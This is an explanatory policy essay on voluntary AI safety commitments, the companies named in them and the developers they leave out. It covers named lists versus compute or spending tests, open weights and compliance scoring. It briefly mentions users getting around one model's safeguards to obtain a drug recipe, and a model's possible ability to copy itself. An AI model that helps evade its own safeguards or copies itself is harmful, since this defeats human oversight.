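# AI safety commitments that bind only named companies, and the developers they leave out

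## What it means to bind AI companies by name

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks from its models it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government called the 16 the "most significant" AI technology companies in the world. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, was not among them, so the commitments did not apply to it. Eight months after the summit, its R1 model drew worldwide attention, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge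 with Western Companies on AI Promises*, ranked it with the best-performing open models in the world.

Since 2023, governments have collected safety promises by approaching a group of companies, getting their agreement to a text, and publishing their names. The result is a *named list*, a set of companies identified by name, to which a commitment or rule applies. A *signatory* is a company that has agreed to the commitment and appears on its list. A *coverage gap* exists when a firm or activity poses the risk that a measure addresses but is not subject to the measure.

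Whether DeepSeek was a coverage gap in January 2025 depends on how dangerous its model was, and the evidence from that month is limited. Singer points to an earlier, weaker version whose safeguards users could easily get around with prompts, and which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. That is much less serious than the severe harms the Seoul text addresses. Singer was more worried about the trend, because Chinese developers were by then clearly working at the frontier.

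### A list of names or a test

The alternative to naming companies is a *criterion-based rule*, which applies to every firm or model that meets a stated test. A company has duties under such a rule from the day it meets the test, even if no official has heard of the company. California's SB 53 is an example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, the statute requires any "frontier developer" to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act sets the limit at 72 hours. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three American states that have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

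The usual test for which developers a rule covers is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute tracks capability closely for a given type of model, and that regulators can define and measure it without much trouble. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. After criticism, its drafters added a second condition, that the compute must have cost at least $100 million.

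Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use that bill to show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its strength to working through a problem at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that nobody considers advanced. It is also open to dispute whether failed training runs count, or the compute used to produce artificial training data, and a developer near the threshold has good reason to prefer the answers that keep it below.

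Their remedy is to base coverage on the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a rule would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They call this "entity-based regulation". The statute would set a spending criterion and name no companies, though the term could suggest a named list. They also consider a compromise in which a single model above the compute threshold would bring the whole company under the rule.

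A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They concede more to the objection that a spending test would miss many of the firms that matter if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. The test would also miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply. Reports that DeepSeek had managed without the most powerful chips, noted by MLex (2025), therefore raise difficulties for criteria as well as for lists of named companies.

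In a mixed form, an authority sets criteria, applies them at regular intervals and publishes the names of the firms that meet them. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, does this every year for the largest banks. The criteria explain why each bank is listed and how others could join the list. Financial regulators may also give a listing legal force through *designation*, a formal decision to place a named firm under special supervision, with or without its agreement. The Seoul list has no criteria for inclusion and does not rely on designation, since companies joined by consent. It can still grow, and the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one round of additions, in February 2025.

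### Why governments use lists

Voluntary commitments from a list of named companies can be arranged quickly because Congress does not have to pass anything. In July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House to announce commitments that, in the words of the announcement, they had chosen to undertake "immediately". AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action" and mentioned an executive order in preparation. A later administration rescinded that order, but nobody formally undid the commitments.

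Officials can also meet with seven companies together and agree on a text, which they could hardly do with every firm that trains a model. The same method works across borders. In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made one set of promises without a treaty, at a time when, as Singer describes, the United States and China had agreed on very little about frontier AI.

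A named list lets its makers avoid defining which developers it covers, at least at first. This is the attraction that matters most for the later history. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, but each document defines it differently. The Seoul definition, in the full text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If a statute used those words to decide whom it covered, they would cause long disputes over how close a match had to be and on which tests. A named list avoids disputes over who has made the commitments, because the signatories know that they signed.

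Most of these commitments contain a *scope clause*, which says which of a signatory's models or activities they cover. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed its clause between rounds. The July 2023 promises covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, most later flagship models qualify. But if the frontier moves with time, only the leading company ever has obligations, and a signatory in second place could keep releasing strong models without incurring any. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's own best, though it still leaves out a signatory's smaller models, even those that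 are very capable by other companies' standards.

### What changes when the weights are open

A language model is mostly a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts gradually until the output is useful. If a developer keeps that file on its own servers, users send in questions and receive answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, correct faults, bar customers or switch the model off.

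An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters others can download and run. The developer gives up those controls over every copy that leaves its servers. It can take the file off its web page and decline to publish the next version, but the copies on other people's machines keep working. They run without any connection to the developer, so it cannot disable them. Their owners can pass them on, or train them further until they no longer refuse the requests the developer trained them to refuse. The developer cannot recall the copies, because it does not know who has them and the owners can make more.

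A promise that binds a named company can do little good once the company has released a model's weights, because whoever modifies the model afterwards has signed nothing. The early commitments left the decision to release to the companies. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien note that the 2023 text had signatories releasing weights "only when intended", without saying how a company should decide. They attribute this to disagreement among the seven signatories, since Meta let users download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were more reluctant. Meta signed in 2023 and again in Seoul, so a developer that publishes weights is not necessarily missing from the list of signatories, though the two often coincide among Chinese developers.

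### Five ways to end up outside

A developer or its model can fall outside a commitment of this kind by at least five routes:

1. The government never invited the company, as may easily happen to a start-up that has released nothing notable by the day officials draw up the invitations.
2. The company had the chance to sign and declined, as Meta did with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
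3. The company came too late, since a laboratory founded in June 2024 could not have been on the Seoul list of May 2024.
4. The company is on the list but the model is outside the scope clause, like a signatory's model that merely equalled GPT-4 in the summer of 2023.
5. The company is on the list but has since merged or emptied. Suppose a larger rival hires away a signatory's researchers: the name stays, attached to a firm that no longer trains frontier models.

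A list of named companies can leave out *new entrants*, which are developers that were founded, or became capable of frontier work, after the list was drawn up. A new entrant can therefore be several years old.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened, because hosts publish who agreed but seldom whom they asked. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but does not name the companies. DeepSeek may have refused, or the hosts may never have asked it. They may have thought it too minor, since Singer also calls it "previously little-known" before January 2025. The remedy depends on the cause. A host can correct an oversight with a letter and add late arrivals through regular updates, but a company that has refused needs a reason to change its mind, and only better drafting can fix a weak scope clause.

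### Coverage and effect

A list can name the right companies without changing what they do. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, three of them had still not given the British government's testing institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

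The Seoul list falls short in both coverage and effect. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment records DeepSeek and Alibaba as not having signed, and Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) as having signed without publishing the safety framework they promised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six such signatories in its tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral and Zhipu.

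Coverage is the easier of the two to check, as long as the date is fixed. A list that was sound when announced may be badly out of date within a year, and it would be unfair to blame the hosts for that as if the list had been flawed from the start. Effect is much harder to check because it requires some idea of what the company would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt for the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

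These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of what they did, so a company could score zero for work it did but did not disclose. Nor does a high score show that signing had any effect. Earlier signatories scored better than later ones, but this could be because the promises worked or because the White House began with the companies that already did most. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the promises, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they changed as a result of signing.

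The same difficulty affects the Seoul frameworks. In the UK government's press release, an OpenAI vice-president says the company adopted its framework the year before, so the summit cannot be credited with it. A company that published its first framework after signing is better evidence that the commitments had an effect, and a signatory that held back a profitable model because of its promise would be stronger evidence still. Comparing signatories with other companies would also help, but some of those companies have made similar promises elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, joined a similar set of Chinese commitments in December 2024.

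Leaving developers out of a commitment can also weaken its effect on the companies it names. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model nears a danger threshold, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Under such a condition, every capable rival outside the commitment gives a signatory a justification for doing less. The public record rarely shows whether the rival is the real reason or a convenient one.

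## The White House commitments of 2023: seven companies, then fifteen, then sixteen

President Biden announced the first seven signatories on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the White House statement that announced Apple's signature, called the earlier signatories "15 leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto and Stability AI in London.

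The announcements contain no criteria for joining beyond the word "leading". Officials seem to have begun with companies they were already talking to. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, the White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, in April 2023 and urged them to consider watermarking their systems' output. In May the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a meeting on cybersecurity followed at the companies' request. By July Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined those four, but the public record does not explain why these three were added.

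The list was still reasonable for its date. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, Tim Fist observed that the seven included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. The eight companies added in September extended the list across the industry more than they filled gaps at the frontier. They included a chip maker and several sellers of business software, and Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all.

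The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) reported that some experts and upstart competitors feared regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies could not afford to comply with it. Few people in 2023 seem to have worried that the list of companies might be missing a dangerous developer.

### The eight promises

The sixteen companies made essentially the same promises:

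1. Test models through *red-teaming*, in which the company's staff and outside experts attack a system to find dangerous behaviour. The tests should consider biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, among other risks.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
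3. Protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from outside attackers and from insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to report faults, for example by paying bounties.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
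8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eighth promise requires little that the companies would not have done anyway. The first requires more, but as Ee and O'Brien noticed at once, the companies never agreed on what should happen when a test goes badly. A signatory could red-team a model, find that it helped with weapons, publish the finding and release the model without breaking the promise.

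Nobody monitored the promises, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, identified one possible legal consequence of breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one. Signatories therefore took on a small legal risk that companies outside the list did not.

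### One model under two scope clauses

Five of the eight promises (on testing, model weights, fault reports, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models that the scope clause covers. The wording of that clause therefore determines most of what a signatory has promised to do.

In the first version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the clause covers "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In brackets, it specifies models more powerful than "any currently released models", including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), covers generative models that are overall more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by ...", and drops the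 examples.

Suppose a signatory whose best model so far is much weaker than GPT-4 releases one in October 2023 that equals GPT-4. The July clause does not cover the new model, because it is not "more powerful" than GPT-4. The company could skip the red-teaming and publish no report without breaking a promise. This holds whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of release, since GPT-4 was already on the market on both dates. The September clause does cover the model, because it is more powerful than any the company had made before, so all five promises apply to it.

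Now suppose that in January 2024 the company releases a smaller, cheaper model that can do nearly everything the October model could. Neither clause covers it, because it is less capable than both GPT-4 and the company's own best model.

Fist pointed out the July result within days of the announcement. The July clause makes sense only if a new model as strong as GPT-4 is also about as hard to misuse. If GPT-4 is already available to anyone who pays, such a model adds little to what a malicious user can do, and a government with limited attention might reasonably want the companies to concentrate on models that can do something new. But a company that spent less on safeguards than OpenAI, or published its model's weights, would add a good deal of risk with a model no stronger than GPT-4.

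The September clause has a different weakness. It compares a company's new model with its earlier ones, so it is unclear whether it covers a company's first model. It might, if any model counts as more powerful than none, or it might cover nothing until the second model. This matters little for the eight companies that signed in September but would matter for a start-up that joined later. The clause also covers models far behind the frontier, since a company that is years behind will still improve on its own best model.

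That may be why the September drafters softened the promises while they widened the scope. The first text requires signatories to pay significant attention to the listed dangers for every major release in scope. The September text requires this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws and contractual obligations, and recognises that companies with different roles have different responsibilities. The September text therefore covers more models but gives signatories more grounds to say that a particular test did not apply.

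Both clauses contain the word "overall", which excludes narrow systems. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS commentators, mentioned researchers who had repurposed a drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool is dangerous even though it isn't more powerful overall than a chatbot. Fist accepted the omission because too many people can build narrow systems for a government to collect promises from them all.

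It is not entirely clear which clause applies to which company. The September announcement presents the new text as a commitment by the eight companies that joined that day, and the White House did not say in 2024 which text Apple had signed. If the first seven kept their original wording, the companies most likely to produce a dangerous model would have the looser terms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be under the clause that exempts a model equal to a rival's, while Adobe and Salesforce would be under the stricter one.

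### Weight security for a company that publishes its weights

In the third promise, signatories agree to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property". They agree to limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights securely, "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". The drafters were thinking of theft, and Bill Drexel of CNAS warned that newer laboratories in particular might underestimate Chinese efforts to steal their models.

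The promise to guard model weights lasts as long as the model does for a company like OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-4 without publishing it, but for Meta it can end on the day of release. While Meta is training a model in scope, it has to guard the weights as carefully as anyone else. Once it offers them for download, they are no longer "unreleased", and since Meta chose to publish them, the release is not "unsanctioned" either. The promise then no longer applies to that model. It still covers the months before publication and any model Meta decides to keep. The early protection is useful because a thief who took the weights during those months would have them before Meta had finished its tests, when Meta could still decide against publishing based on the results.

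The White House's press summary went a little further than the third commitment, adding that companies agreed weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Under that wording, a company still only had to consider the risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the line "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". Meta had released Llama 2, a language model with downloadable weights, in the week of the White House announcement, and an uncensored version of one of its variants appeared online a day later. The third commitment would have made no difference to Llama 2, because its weights were already public. The model would not have met the July clause anyway, since Fist described GPT-4 as the best general-purpose system of the day.

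Open weights affect other promises too. Fist noted that a release can undo much of what the red-teaming achieved, because users can retrain their copies. Michael Depp, also at CNAS, raised a problem with outsiders reporting weaknesses. A company can fix a model on its own servers for every user at once, but each user of a model like Llama 2 has to patch their own copy, and a careless public report may mainly help attackers.

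### How the sixteen companies scored

A year after the first announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done to keep their promises, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues assessed the companies in much more detail, scoring each of the sixteen signatories on 30 indicators.

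A company earned a point when its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on about 76 percent before discussing the rest. That is low agreement for yes-or-no questions, and they traced much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean many things, and they gave Meta the point for its work with child-safety organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

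OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off at the end of 2024.

Some of these points mean little. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92 percent, because the researchers gave full marks by default to companies that make no audio or image models. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the listed risks and got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

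Weight security had the lowest average score. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each. The paper's text counts Palantir among the eleven, but its table of individual scores gives Palantir all three points. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average rises from 17 to 23 percent, a figure that also appears in the paper. No frontier developer's score would change.

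A zero on weight security is also weaker evidence of a broken promise than a zero on public reporting, because a company that discloses how it protects its model weights could help thieves steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they reply that at least one company publicly met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. Meta's zero is even harder to interpret because the company was publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models.

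### Whether signing made a difference

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. One might conclude from these figures that signing early or belonging to the Forum leads a company to do more.

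But the two comparisons involve almost the same companies, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, below the September group's average, though its score is not conclusive because the start-up had by then lost its leaders to Microsoft. Still, the July group's whole advantage comes from the other six, which are either very large or devoted to frontier research and have staff to do the safety work and write it up. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the promises better, since both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something.

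Forum membership also raised the scores directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a forum that shares information on risks. These account for two points out of 30, only a small part of the gap of about ten points between members and non-members.

The researchers could not measure the effect of signing because they had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The automated part of their search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could credit a signatory with work it had finished before it signed. Because the researchers scored only signatories, the study doesn't show whether the average of 53 percent is better than a frontier developer would have managed without a promise. Scoring xAI and Mistral on the same 30 indicators at the end of 2024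 would have been a useful start, though they might have differed from the signatories in other ways.

The figures are also out of date, because they describe the flagship models of late 2024, which the companies have since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's grades of July 2026 are more recent, but they cover nine developers and follow the institute's own criteria, so they cannot serve as an update on the eight promises.

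### After January 2025

The commitments survived the change of administration and have no fixed end date. The companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whose regulations would count, so it is debatable whether a state law such as California's SB 53 is enough. Even so, state law now covers some of the same issues. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework to meet the requirements of SB 53, among others, and it covers the protection of model weights.

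Early in 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 promises from its website. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the deletion, which the company appeared not to have announced, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the promises. Later that year Wang and colleagues still praised Anthropic's web page tracking its commitments as an example for the industry. In July 2026 the company's entries on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reports cited the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, among others, but not the White House promises.

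A more direct test came in the spring of 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available without a safety report. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* quoted the sixth commitment against the company. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short document and promised a fuller report with the final version. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged "inaccurate".

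The 2023 wording leaves room for that answer, because the sixth commitment applies to "new significant model public releases within scope" and Google had labelled the model a "preview". The company could argue that the real release was still to come, though the argument is weak when any member of the public can use the preview. Google could also have questioned whether the model was in scope. It clearly was if the July clause refers to the frontier of July 2023, but if the frontier moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to be better than every rival at the time. No official body was responsible for deciding. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that when the lawmakers took up the complaint that August, Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and cited the Seoul text. So the 2023 promises kept some value as a standard that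 journalists and critics could quote, even after the government that obtained them had left office.

### Where the thirteen developers stood

Of the thirteen developers that recur in these cases, seven signed the commitments and six did not sign in any of the three rounds. The scores come from Wang and colleagues and are for the end of 2024.

| Developer | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed July 2023 | 83% |
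| Anthropic | Signed July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | Signed July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Signed July 2023 | 73% |
| Meta | Signed July 2023 | 67% |
| Amazon | Signed July 2023 | 67% |
| Nvidia | Signed September 2023 | 50% |
| xAI | Not on the list | Not scored |
| Mistral | Not on the list | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | Not scored |
| Moonshot | Not on the list | Not scored |
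| Zhipu | Not on the list | Not scored |

Microsoft and Amazon were thus among the first to sign in 2023, although neither joined the White House accord of September 2026.

The public record does not show whether the White House approached any of the six absentees. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded in 2023, so officials could easily have overlooked them that July. This does not explain why they were still missing a year later, when the White House added Apple. The Chinese companies were unlikely to be invited, since the White House consulted 20 governments about the commitments and China's was not one of them. Refusal is a less likely explanation for xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, because all three signed broadly similar promises in Seoul in May 2024.

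## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies that appeared after them

Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined on 7 February 2025.

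One paragraph of the Seoul text repeats most of the White House promises, including those on red-teaming and unreleased weights. This added little for the nine earlier signatories, but it extended the promises to xAI and to companies in four more countries. Every signatory also made a new promise, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris.

### What a signatory has to do

The text, as AGORA reproduces it, groups the duties under three outcomes:

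- **Managing risk.** A signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it will keep risks below them, and lays down what it will do if a model reaches one.
- **Accountability.** It gives named roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the people who carry out this work, and keeps its internal arrangements under review.
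- **Transparency.** It reports publicly on how it is doing all this, and explains what part governments, academics and other outsiders play. It may hold back details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds belongs to the first outcome.

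OpenAI's framework shows how this might work. In the version quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development. If no safeguards were good enough, the Seoul promise would require OpenAI to stop developing the model.

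In this sequence, OpenAI itself would choose the threshold, run the tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul text, companies should seek input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but no government can overrule them. A signatory that sets high thresholds has therefore promised less than one that sets low ones. If a signatory never publishes any thresholds, nobody outside the company can identify the point at which it has promised to stop.

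In principle, the promise is harder to keep for a company that publishes its model weights. OpenAI can count filters and account bans as safeguards, but an open-weight developer loses both on release. Its safeguards should therefore become inadequate at a lower level of capability than OpenAI's would.

The scope clause covers only frontier models, so a signatory behind the frontier could argue that it has no models to assess. It would still have to publish a framework, because that duty applies to the organisation regardless of which models it has built.

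Companies may also change their approach, as long as they say so publicly and give their reasons. The text contains nothing about how a company could leave, or what happens to its promises if another firm buys it.

### How the list grew, and stopped growing

The commitments do not describe how a company can join. MLex learned of the four additions from an updated document on the UK government's website, and the British technology ministry did not respond to its questions. The British government evidently maintains the list, but it is unclear whether the four companies asked to join or officials approached them. It is also unclear whether South Korea, as co-host, had to agree.

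The new signatories were added on a Friday, and the Paris summit began the following Monday, so the text, read literally, gave them three days to publish a framework. Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating programming, had already published one in July 2024, so it could sign without doing anything new. Nvidia published its framework later in 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one by the end of 2025.

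Magic's case also shows that the hosts could admit a small company nine months after the summit. They do not seem to have done so again. The UK government's page was last updated on 7 February 2025, and METR still counted 20 signatories in December 2025.

### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

Neither of the next two summits produced a new list of companies making commitments on severe risks. The main document from Paris was a statement by governments on topics such as sustainability, human rights and inclusion. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 57 states that endorsed it, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, and mention no new company commitments from that summit.

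Just before the Paris summit, the OECD launched a tool for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the companies supporting it. But the tool was for reporting on an existing code, and participation has been patchy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found substantial reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none from Meta, xAI or Mistral.

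Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. Singh and colleagues name Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI among them. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* adds Soket, another Indian developer.

These companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test the systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both promises are worthwhile, but a company could keep them and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Fortune that risks such as loss of control were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Singh and colleagues note that the governments'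 own declaration does not contain the word "safety".

The New Delhi list does not address severe risks, so a developer's absence from it does not create a gap in coverage of those risks. The Seoul list is still the most recent from these summits that does address them. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Who published a framework

Three of the original 16 signatories had safety policies by May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic's dates from September 2023, OpenAI's from December 2023 and Google DeepMind's from May 2024. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues (2024) found only one other company with a policy, Magic, which had not yet signed the commitments.

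The signatories had until 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, to publish their frameworks. An early-2025 version of METR's tracker lists frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories. Ten of the 11 were among the original 16 signatories, including xAI, which had published only a draft. By December 2025 Nvidia had also published one, bringing the total to 12.

Of the remaining eight companies, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the six that had published nothing relevant: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and treats all eight as having failed to keep the promise.

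No later count covers all the signatories. The Future of Life Institute assessed seven of them in July 2026 and found frameworks from five, but still none from Mistral or Zhipu.

These dates are good evidence that the commitments changed what some companies did. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with frameworks had announced them that year. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI had no framework in September 2024 but had at least a draft in early 2025. Some might have written one anyway, but it would be a strange coincidence for so many to finish just as a promise fell due. Later revisions are harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments, because European and Californian laws now also call for such frameworks.

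The companies that missed the deadline suffered no visible penalty. The official page last changed three days before the deadline, so it lists Mistral and Zhipu the same way as Anthropic. Anyone checking which signatories kept the promise has to consult METR or another outside group. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about mandatory rules in May 2024, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

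In 2026, Mistral defended its record by arguing that the institute's index penalises open models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it said that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone. The criticism may be fair for some of the index's indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. Meta published one while also releasing weights. A framework from a company like Mistral would be especially informative because the company would have to explain which dangerous capabilities would lead it to keep a model's weights private.

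### What the frameworks say about stopping

A company can publish a framework that leaves out some of what it promised in Seoul. EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release from nine days after the deadline, announced the watchdog's own tracker of the original 16 companies. According to the tracker, most had not met every part of the promise. These included Mistral, which had no framework, and Meta and xAI, which had published something.

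In December 2025, nine of the 12 frameworks METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six companies had both halves of the promise to stop in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

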